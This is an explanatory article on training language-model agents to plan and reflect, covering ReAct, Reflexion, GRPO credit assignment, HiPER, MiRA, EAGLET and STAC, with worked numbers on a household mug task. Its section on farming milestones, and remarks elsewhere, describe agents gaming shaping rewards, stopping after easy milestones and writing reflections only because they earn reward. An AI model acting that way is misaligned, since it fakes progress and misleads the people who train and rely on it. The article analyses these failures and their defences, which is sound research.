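# Training language-model agents to plan before acting and reflect afterwards

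## How agents work, and what planning and reflection add

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent uses such a model to do a task that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug or buying something from a website. The model writes an action, software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next action. Agents often make a mistake partway through a task and then base later actions on it. One response is to train the model to state its sub-goals (the intermediate states it is aiming for) before it acts, and to reflect by assessing what it has done and what it should change. Researchers disagree about whether this training helps and how to do it.

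### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent loop in a form that much later work keeps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on the context, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything that has happened so far. ReAct also lets the agent write free text, called a "thought". A thought doesn't change the environment or bring back an observation, but it joins the context, so every later action depends on it. A plan written at step 1 can help because it is still in the context at step 30, but any mistake made at step 1 is still there too.

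A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning and actions. The harness is the software that runs the loop, executes the actions and decides how much of the record stays in the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A comparison of two training methods therefore means little unless both agents run in the same harness.

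### Why errors compound

If an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, its chance of completing the task is $p^{20}$. At 95% per step, that is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the agent fails nearly two times in three. At 99% per step, it is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task an agent can finish with success rate $s$. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the length is about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps when $p$ is 95% and 69 steps when $p$ is 99%, so raising per-step accuracy by four percentage points lets the agent finish a task about five times as long.

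The sum assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that errors can never be repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this was true of bigger models too. The exception was Qwen3's "thinking" models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to check themselves did not fully fix the problem. This suggests that training models to reflect may work better than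 prompting them to, but the thinking models also dropped their old reasoning from the context, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a real task. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that a constant risk per minute of human working time fitted the data well, which would mean that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces an apparent decline even if the risk within each task never changes. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations. The kind of task also matters.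 In the 10,664 trajectories of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell fastest where one misapplied edit spoiled every later step.

The second assumption, that the agent repairs no errors, matters more here. Suppose the 95% agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm. Its effective accuracy is then 97.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs four in five errors, its chance rises to 82%, the same as the 99% agent without repairs.

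*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent's run with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and failed. With illustrative values of a 3% chance per step of picking up an error and a 5% chance per step that an unrepaired error ends the run, an agent that never recovers has about an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps. That rises to 44% if the agent has a 10% chance per step of repairing an error, and to 77% if it has a 50% chance.

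Measured recovery rates vary a lot. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of tool use and had a stronger model mark the errors. Errors appeared in 79% of the trajectories on one test and 96% on the other, and the agent recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. With a 19% recovery rate, the 36% in the calculation above becomes 44%. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports much higher rates for five stronger models in a setting where explicit checks exposed the failures. Within seven further checks, the agents had repaired 88% of failed goals on the shortest workloads and 73% on the longest. Detecting an error and recovering from it are separate abilities, and explicit checks do much of the detection for the agent. The models also differ, so the checks are not the only cause of the gap.

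Agents that repair all their errors also finish the task more often. In 727 runs that contained errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they had repaired every error, 20.6% where they had repaired none, and 18.0% where they had repaired only some. Leaving some errors unrepaired in these runs did about as much damage as leaving them all. Easy tasks probably inflate the 60.0% figure, because they make both repair and completion more likely. Some errors cannot be repaired, because later actions may not be able to reverse what an early one did to the environment (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, *AgentRewind*, 2026).

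### A clean mug for the coffee machine

One small task can illustrate most of the ideas that follow. It comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a set of text games built from an existing household simulator. An agent is told to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. It perceives and acts on the simulated household only through text, typing commands such as "go to countertop 1" or "take mug 1 from countertop 1" and reading a line or two in reply.

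Before acting, the agent might write down three sub-goals:

1. Be holding a mug.
2. Have washed that mug at the sink.
3. Have put the washed mug in the coffee machine.

Now suppose the agent finds a mug on the countertop and puts it straight into the coffee machine. ALFWorld replies that the mug is now in the coffee machine, but the mug is dirty and the task is not done. This is a silent failure, an error that produces no error message. Other mistakes are slightly easier to notice. If the agent tries to wash the mug while standing at the countertop, ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" but gives no reason. Yao and colleagues print a trajectory in which an agent that wrote no thoughts tried to wash a knife this way. It never went to the sink, and it kept moving between the same countertops and repeating the same commands until the end of the record.

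Back at the coffee machine, the agent might write: "The mug is in the machine but the task has not ended. It asks for a clean mug, and I never washed this one. I should take it out, wash it at the sink and bring it back." This is an in-attempt reflection, and it comes in time to save the attempt. If the agent never notices, it may search cabinets for another mug until its steps run out. It might then write: "I put the mug in the machine without washing it. Next time I will go to the sink first." This is a between-attempt reflection, and it is useful only if the agent can start over, which it can do freely in a text game but not after sending a customer the wrong email.

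### Prompting came first

The first agents to plan and reflect in this way had no training for it. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B without changing its weights, and put one or two worked examples in its prompt for each of their household and shopping tasks. The household examples contained thoughts that broke the goal into parts, tracked which parts were complete and guessed where an object might be. On 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best prompt without the thoughts. On "clean and place" tasks, which include the mug example, the figures were 58% and 42%. The average over six ReAct prompts was only 57%, so success depended a good deal on which examples the prompt contained.

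*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later examined that dependence by varying the examples in the prompt. It found that the gains came from how closely the examples resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. If that is right, the prompted model was largely copying a pattern, and its ability to plan was less general than one might conclude from the headline numbers.

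*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) next added reflection between attempts. When an agent fails a task, it writes a short lesson and tries again with the lesson in its prompt. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a further call to a language model turns the score and the trajectory into the lesson. On ALFWorld, the agent kept its last three lessons in memory and solved 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated trials. An agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial.

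Shinn and colleagues print a sample reflection from an agent that had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, it said it should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second. The order was hardly the problem, since both were on the same desk. But the reflection also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt the agent went there, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. A reflection can therefore help even when its diagnosis is wrong, which makes it hard to judge reflections by whether they help.

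Both methods relied heavily on what the untrained model could already do. In its best-performing ALFWorld setup, Reflexion used a hand-written rule, rather than the model, to detect failure. The rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. The model still had to decide what to write and whether to act on it later, and its existing abilities were sometimes not enough. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on a programming test with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no improvement and its reflections were unhelpful. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 scored 60% with no reflection, 68% with reflection plus tests that it wrote and ran, and 52% with reflection but no tests.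 The score fell without tests because the model had no evidence of what was wrong and broke working code by editing it.

A model may fail to act on a correct reflection. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, report that a strong model could repeat a mistake after reading a reflection that named it, or switch between wrong actions from earlier attempts. They therefore had the program force the corrected action at the right step and disable clicks that had already failed. This works for clicks on a web page, and the alternative is to change the model itself.

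### Two ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each word of an example text more likely in its context. For an agent, the examples are trajectories. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories for a question-answering test. ReAct had been the worst of four prompting methods at the two smaller model sizes, but after fine-tuning it was the best. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct trajectories outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods.

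Agents trained to imitate examples are weak in situations the examples leave out. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that imitation teaches fixed patterns and leaves agents unable to recover from unforeseen errors. For example, if the expert always washes the mug first, the agent never sees what to do with a dirty mug in the coffee machine. A result from Shridhar and colleagues points the same way. They trained one network on recorded demonstrations and an identical one on situations it reached through its own actions, with the same expert supplying the right action in each. In the visual version of the household, the second network solved 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones, while the first solved 6% and 5%.

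Reinforcement learning trains the agent without the examples. The agent attempts tasks and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions from high-reward attempts more likely. Zhang and colleagues define the reward at each step as a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at that step, or zero. An outcome reward uses only the task reward, so the mug agent would receive 1 when a clean mug is in the machine and 0 if that never happens. A process reward adds the reward for progress, which might be given for a sound list of sub-goals, for reaching the sink with the mug in hand, or for a reflection. Process rewards give the agent more information, but someone has to decide what to reward, and an agent rewarded for every reflection may learn to write them when nothing is wrong.

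### GRPO and the problem of credit

Many of the training methods in dispute build on GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced for mathematics problems. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO saves that expense by making several attempts at the same task and comparing them with each other. If the rewards are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

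$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every word the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference version of itself.

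If the agent makes four attempts at the mug task and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would then have an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. If all four had failed, every numerator would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

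*VeriGate* (2026) stresses that every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose that in the fourth attempt the agent put a dirty mug in the machine, noticed the mistake, and went back to wash it. The mistake and the reflection that corrected it both receive +1. If in the second attempt the agent wrote a good plan and washed the mug but then left it on the countertop, the plan and the washing receive −1 along with the final error. Working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame is the credit assignment problem, which plain GRPO does not address within a trajectory.

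The errors in credit tend to average out over thousands of attempts, because washing the mug will appear more often in successes than in failures. But longer tasks need more attempts for this to happen, and Chen and colleagues find the same pattern across their survey: a single reward at the end gives the learner less information as the number of steps rises. *DeepSeekMath* already contained a variant with process rewards, in which a separate model scores each step, the scores are normalized across the group, and each word's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Different steps therefore get different credit, which is accurate if the scoring model is right about them.

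### Where researchers test agents

Seven environments recur in this literature. They differ in how much information they give an agent when something goes wrong, which affects how much the agent can use when it reflects.

| Environment | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Finds, cleans, heats, cools and places household objects by text command; 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks in unseen rooms | The household reaches the goal state |
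| ScienceWorld | Carries out school-level science experiments in a text simulation, such as melting a substance or testing whether it conducts electricity | A score that gives partial credit for stages of the experiment |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated store of 1.18 million real products and buys one that fits a request | The purchase meets every requirement; a separate score gives partial credit |
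| WebArena-Lite | Completes 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site | Checks on the answer or on the final state of the site |
| AppWorld | Writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, such as email and payments | Tests on the apps' final data, including tests for unwanted changes |
| BFCL multi-turn | Calls software functions over several turns of a conversation (BFCL is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard) | The calls and the resulting system state match a reference |
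| τ²-bench | Handles customer-service cases with a simulated customer who can also act, for instance by changing a phone's settings | Mainly checks on the final state of the records or the device |

### What divides the field

Some researchers would train agents to state sub-goals before acting, reasoning that this divides a long task into a series of shorter ones. Others would teach reflection directly, using worked examples and rewarding reflective steps as they occur, as the RLVMR method does. A third group would reward only task success, and expects planning and reflection to emerge wherever they help. Another proposal is to reward a reflection based on what happens next, such as whether the following attempt goes better.

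These camps disagree first about what to reward. That disagreement rests on a factual question, which is whether an agent can find its own errors when no test or error message points to them. If it can't, training may produce fluent reflections on the wrong mistake. The camps also disagree about whether to trust a model's written reasoning once that reasoning earns reward. The model may write "I never washed this mug" because that is what went wrong, or because similar sentences have earned reward before.

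## The case for training agents to state sub-goals before acting

Supporters of this approach argue that agents lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and that a single reward at the end doesn't show which actions contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem). Stating sub-goals might help with both, because the agent can check its next action against the current sub-goal and training can credit each part of the attempt separately.

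*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get stuck partway through a task. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort other models' failures on WebArena-Lite by type, and its labels matched human labels in 37 of 40 test cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in 48% of its attempts, repeating an action or going round in a loop. No other type of failure made up more than about 11%.

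*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument about credit assignment. When ordinary trained agents succeed, their attempts fall into segments, such as finding a cup, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. But the agents never state these segments, and training doesn't take them into account. The same agents sometimes abandon a segment halfway, or go to the cabinet before they have a cup. Peng and colleagues propose making the segments explicit and assigning credit segment by segment.

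### HiPER: one model, two levels of credit

HiPER uses a single model to plan and act. At each turn, the agent writes the word KEEP or SWITCH, then a short sub-goal, then an action. After KEEP it repeats its current sub-goal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. On the mug task, it might begin with SWITCH, "find a mug" and "go to countertop 1". It would then keep that sub-goal while it searched, and switch to "wash the mug" once it was holding one. Because the agent writes sub-goals one at a time instead of listing them all in advance, each new one can depend on what the agent has just found.

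Peng and colleagues trained the agent without any example plans. They used a form of PPO, an older method than GRPO that trains a second model, the critic, alongside the agent. The agent earns a reward of 10 for completing a task and loses 0.1 for each badly formatted turn. It also loses a small amount for each KEEP, to stop it from holding on to one sub-goal for the whole attempt.

The critic makes two estimates of future reward. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is what the agent can expect if it chooses a new sub-goal in situation $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s, o)$ is what it can expect if it pursues sub-goal $o$ from there. The decision to keep or switch has the advantage

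$$A^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big)$$

where $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and $\beta_t$ is the probability the agent gave to SWITCH. Suppose the agent has just picked up the mug. A new sub-goal is worth 6, carrying on with "find a mug" is worth 4, and the agent had a 30% chance of switching. If it switches, the advantage is $0.7 \times 2 = +1.4$. If it keeps the old sub-goal, the advantage is $-0.3 \times 2 = -0.6$.

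To score the sub-goals themselves, HiPER treats all the turns spent on one sub-goal as a single large step. If sub-goal $k$ starts at turn $b_k$ and lasts $d_k$ turns, its basic score is

$$\delta_k = R_k + \gamma^{d_k} V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward earned during those turns, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sub-goal's advantage is $\delta_k$ plus a weighted sum of the scores of all later sub-goals, with smaller weights for more distant ones.

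Actions get a similar calculation turn by turn:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_k)$$

An action's advantage is the sum of these scores, again with shrinking weights, up to the end of the segment, where the sub-goal changes. On every turn of the segment except the last, $V_{\text{next}}$ is the critic's $V^{\text{low}}$ for the next turn. On the last turn, it is $V^{\text{high}}$, which accounts for everything that happens afterwards.

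HiPER uses this cutoff to address the credit problem. If the agent washes the mug and then leaves it on the countertop, the washing can still earn positive credit if the critic gives the situation a high value once the mug is clean. The sub-goal "wash the mug" is less protected from the later mistake, because its own sum runs to the end of the attempt. Both kinds of credit depend on the critic's estimates. Peng and colleagues prove that the method gives correct updates on average, but they assume a perfect critic.

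The HiPER paper tested its method on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, most averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
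| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

The advantage was larger on some tasks with several dependent stages. When the smaller model had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 91% of the time with HiPER, 76% with GiGPO and 56% with GRPO. The 7B model also learned faster with HiPER. It passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, compared with about 140 with PPO or GRPO.

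Peng and colleagues also gave the baselines HiPER's three-part format without changing how they assign credit, which helps separate the effect of stating sub-goals from that of HiPER's new credit assignment. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, PPO rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO from 86.7% to 91.1%, while GRPO fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. For PPO, the format alone closed about half the gap to HiPER.

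The other half may come from credit assignment, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because only HiPER included a penalty on KEEP. Without the penalty, HiPER scored only 76.6%, below PPO in the same format. With any penalty between 0.1 and 0.5, it scored above 90%. The evidence that stating sub-goals helps is therefore less confounded than the evidence for HiPER's formulas.

### MiRA: rewards for milestones

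HiPER pays the agent only for finishing the task, apart from its small penalties. MiRA, the training method that Wang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, also pays it for getting partway. (RLVMR also pays for steps that the agent tags as planning.)

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, breaks each web task into milestones, usually four. For the task "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", the milestones were to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and identify the total. The same model then checks which milestones an attempt has reached.

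These milestones are a good but imperfect guide to progress. When a successful attempt and a failed attempt are picked at random, the successful one has completed a larger share of its milestones about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. But only 60% of successful attempts completed every milestone, so agents often found another route, and 21% of the attempts that completed every milestone still failed.

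Wang and colleagues turned the milestones into a reward as follows:

1. They collected attempts at 1,237 tasks and kept the successful ones, leaving out those that looped or took 15 steps or more.
2. They labeled each step with a progress score between 0 and 1, rising smoothly from one milestone to the next. If an agent reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, its score at step 3 is 0.5.
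3. They trained a model, $P$, to predict this score from the goal, the current page and the actions so far.
4. During reinforcement learning, they added the change in predicted progress to the ordinary reward $r$ for finishing the task:

$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.3. A separate critic, $V$, learned to predict final success only. The advantage of each action then mixed a one-step estimate with the total reward $G_t$ that the agent actually went on to collect:

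$$A_t = \lambda\,\big(r'_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training ran in six phases. After each phase, the researchers chose new tasks similar to those the agent had failed, mostly from a pool of 1,573 that did not overlap with the test.

The open model Gemma 3 12B, used as the agent, solved 6.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks before any training and 30.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised the fine-tuned model's success rate to 33.3% with DigiRL and 35.1% with WebRL, two earlier methods, and to 43.0% with MiRA. MiRA's lead over WebRL is about 13 of the 165 tasks.

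Without the progress reward, MiRA's success rate was about 35%, so the milestones seem to account for most of its gain. Other parts of the design also mattered. When the advantage used only the one-step estimate, success fell to around 25% early in training because the critic was still unreliable, then recovered to about 37%. With a different rule for updating the model, success reached only 33%.

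MiRA supports only part of the case for stating sub-goals, because the trained agent does not write any. It reads the task, its past actions and the current page, then writes the next action. The milestones appear only in the reward. The result is good evidence that intermediate goals help with credit assignment, but it does not show whether the agent benefits from having a plan in its context. Wang and colleagues also point out that milestones can't help an agent that never reaches the first one.

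### How an agent can farm milestones

Suppose the mug agent gets a reward of 1 for completing its task and 0.3 each time it picks up a mug. It can put the mug down and pick it up again, and four pickups earn more reward than completing the task. Rewarding each milestone only once would stop this loop, but the agent could still learn to collect the easy milestones and neglect the hard last step.

Potential-based shaping is a standard defense. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a score for how far along each situation is, and adds this to the reward at each step:

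$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation before the action and $s'$ the situation after it. Let the potential be 0.5 when the agent is holding a mug and 0 when it is not, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Picking up the mug earns $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = +0.45$. Putting it down earns $0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The second reward comes one step later, so the discount shrinks it to $-0.45$, and the loop earns exactly nothing.

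The same cancellation happens for any loop and any potential that depends only on the situation. Wang and colleagues reproduce a general proof that adding $F$ does not change which behavior is best. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't make farming the best strategy.

MiRA's reward is similar but lacks the required $\gamma$ in front of the first term. It uses $P(s') - P(s)$, although MiRA discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$. With the numbers above, the reward would be +0.5 for picking up the mug and −0.5 for putting it down, which the discount shrinks to −0.45. The loop would then give a net reward of 0.05. Multiplying by MiRA's $\alpha$ of 0.3 reduces this to 0.015, so the flaw is probably minor in practice.

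There seems to be a bigger gap at the end of an attempt. For the guarantee to hold, the potential has to return to a fixed value such as zero when the attempt ends, so that the agent loses whatever bonus it collected along the way. MiRA's published algorithm doesn't do this, so an agent that gets three quarters of the way and then stops with a wrong answer keeps a bonus of roughly $0.3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.23$, before discounting. $P$ is also a learned estimate that keeps changing during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that progress signals of this kind no longer meet the strict conditions, but use them because they are practical.

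Their results depend on the weight $\alpha$ given to the milestone reward. On a validation set, success was 30.9% with no milestone reward and 36.4% with $\alpha = 0.3$, but it fell to 28.5% at 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8. They attribute the fall to agents pursuing milestones at the expense of the task. MiRA's agent got stuck partway in about 21% of cases, compared with 33% for the fine-tuned model, but it stopped at a wrong page or answer in about 31%. We would expect this from an agent that had learned to collect milestones and stop, but it isn't proof, because wrong endings became more common in all the trained agents, including those without milestone rewards.

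### EAGLET: a separate planner

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced EAGLET in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*. They trained a second model, the planner, to write plans for the acting model, or executor, without training the executor itself. The planner reads the task and writes one plan, which the executor receives along with its instructions.

Training the planner takes two stages. In the first, a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reads tasks with recorded solutions and writes a plan for each. Two executors then attempt every task with and without the plan. One is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the other is the same model after GiGPO training, which makes it much better at these tasks. The researchers discard any plan that makes either executor do worse, then fine-tune the planner, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, on the rest.

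The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The planner writes several plans for each task, and each plan earns a reward based on how much it helps an executor:

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} (1+c)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the executor scores higher with the plan than without it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The executor took $n$ steps without the plan and $m$ steps with it, and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c$ were 0.05, a plan that turned a failure in 20 steps into a success in 15 would earn $1.05^5 \approx 1.28$. The planner's total reward is the sum of the results from both executors, plus 1 for correct formatting.

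This reward is harder to exploit than a milestone reward because, apart from the formatting point, the planner earns nothing unless an executor does better on the task. The planner also gets no credit when the executor would have succeeded anyway, so on ALFWorld, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, it isn't rewarded for making a success quicker.

Si and colleagues tested the planner with several executors on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They compared it with MPO, an earlier trained planner that relied on people to correct its training plans. The table gives average scores out of 100.

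| Executor | No plan | MPO's plan | EAGLET's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after GiGPO training | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

A small planner improved much stronger executors, including ones that weren't used in its training. The weakest executor gained about 20 points and the strongest about 4. Plans also reduced the number of steps needed. GPT-5 averaged 9.4 steps per task on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld with plans, compared with 11.4 without them.

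Both stages of training raised the score. With GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, the full method scored 84.0, compared with 77.0 without fine-tuning and 79.6 without reinforcement learning. The score fell to 81.7 when the researchers kept the bad plans, and to 81.5 when they rewarded the planner for a single executor's score instead of its improvement.

Si and colleagues also report that EAGLET needs about 50 rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with about 400 for GiGPO. This comparison understates the training EAGLET depends on, since one of the two executors used to judge its plans had already been trained with GiGPO. A more basic limitation is that the planner writes its plan before the executor has seen anything, and doesn't revise it if the executor finds something unexpected. It can advise washing the mug before going to the coffee machine, but it can't know where the mug is.

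### How much comes from planning alone?

An agent can plan at run time without special training, so a good score from a trained planner does not by itself show that the training was worthwhile.

EAGLET reports an average score of 75.5 on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1 as the executor and no plan. A plan written by GPT-4.1 without planner training raised the score to 79.5, and a plan from a much smaller, trained planner raised it to 84.0.

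Wang and colleagues also tested planning at run time, separately from MiRA. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of milestones and had it check at each step which ones it had reached, whether it had finished the current one and what should come next. Success on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0% to 32.1% with no change to the model's weights. This gain is similar to the roughly 8 points that milestone rewards in training added for Gemma, but the two results come from different models and don't show how much one agent would gain from both methods.

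Planning without training can make a small model perform worse. HiPER's format helped only after training. When Peng and colleagues applied it to the untrained 1.5B model, success on ALFWorld fell from 8.3% to 2.9%, possibly because the model struggled to follow the instructions.

Frontier models can gain from better planning without any training. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) compared two agents with the same model, the same helpers (called workers) and the same limit on model calls. The simpler agent chose each step in one call, using its whole history. The other kept a short summary of its progress and went through four stages before each step: it assessed what it had learned, proposed options, weighed them against the remaining budget, and gave instructions to the workers. This four-stage process is broader than stating a sub-goal, but the comparison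 tests the same idea, that agents should think separately about what to do next.

Agents scored higher with the four stages than without them in all 12 combinations of three frontier models and four benchmarks. The average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with the four stages and 63.7% without them.

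Both agents use the same models, so training can't explain the difference. But they differ in memory and in how they summarize their work, as well as in how they plan, and Dahal and colleagues did not test these differences separately. The agents also used different shares of their budgets. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, so some of the other agent's gain may come from working longer.

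These results weaken the case for training when the model is already strong and the user can accept extra computation. Training matters more for small models, which may be unable to follow a planning format without it.

### Choosing when to plan

The main objection is that planning at every step uses extra tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and can make an agent unstable. Dahal and colleagues found that, with a budget of 400 calls on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the four planning stages and 62.7% without them. Planning came out ahead only with larger budgets, by 67.2% to 65.3% at 1,200 calls. On chess problems, planning did worse even with a generous budget, and a preliminary look at the records suggested that the agent kept reconsidering answers that were already right.

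More thinking did not always help on the web either. Wang and colleagues varied how many thinking tokens Gemini could use at each step. The success rate rose from about 24% with 256 tokens to 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384. Letting the model decide how long to think gave 32.1% and took about 17 seconds per step, compared with 19 for the 8,192-token limit.

The objection that planning requires extra text is weaker against HiPER and EAGLET. A HiPER sub-goal is a few words long, and its format replaces the free-form thoughts that a ReAct agent would write. EAGLET plans only once. But instability is a particular problem for HiPER, because the agent can change its sub-goal at every turn.

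Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, used HiPER to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and found that it changed sub-goals too often. By the end of training on ALFWorld, it replaced a sub-goal that had lasted only one turn on 55% of all turns. A sub-goal that changes every turn only describes the next action. The opposite fault, keeping a sub-goal for eight turns or more, occurred on 15% of turns.

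Their remedy, called STAC, trains the agent to choose better moments to replan. It changes only the advantage of the KEEP or SWITCH decision:

$$A' = \bar{A}^{\text{switch}} - 0.1\,c_{\text{short}} - 0.1\,c_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $\bar{A}^{\text{switch}}$ is HiPER's own advantage for the decision, rescaled. The penalty $c_{\text{short}}$ is 1 if the agent drops a sub-goal after a single turn, and $c_{\text{stale}}$ is 1 if it keeps one that has already lasted eight turns. Each is otherwise 0. The limit of eight comes from dividing the 50 turns allowed by 5.6, the number of sub-goals in a typical solved ALFWorld task, and rounding down.

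With this change, the agent dropped sub-goals too early on 7% of turns instead of 55%, and the average sub-goal lasted four turns. Success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. With another small model, Llama 3.2 1B, success rose from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld. Each figure averages only three training runs, and one of the HiPER runs collapsed, with almost none of its output in a readable format, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding collapse.

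Steadier planning was not always better. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised both penalties from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent made even fewer badly timed decisions, but its success on ALFWorld fell to 87.5%. An agent sometimes needs to change its plan after one turn, for instance when it finds the mug in the first cabinet it opens. STAC also saves few tokens, because the agent still copies out any sub-goal it keeps.

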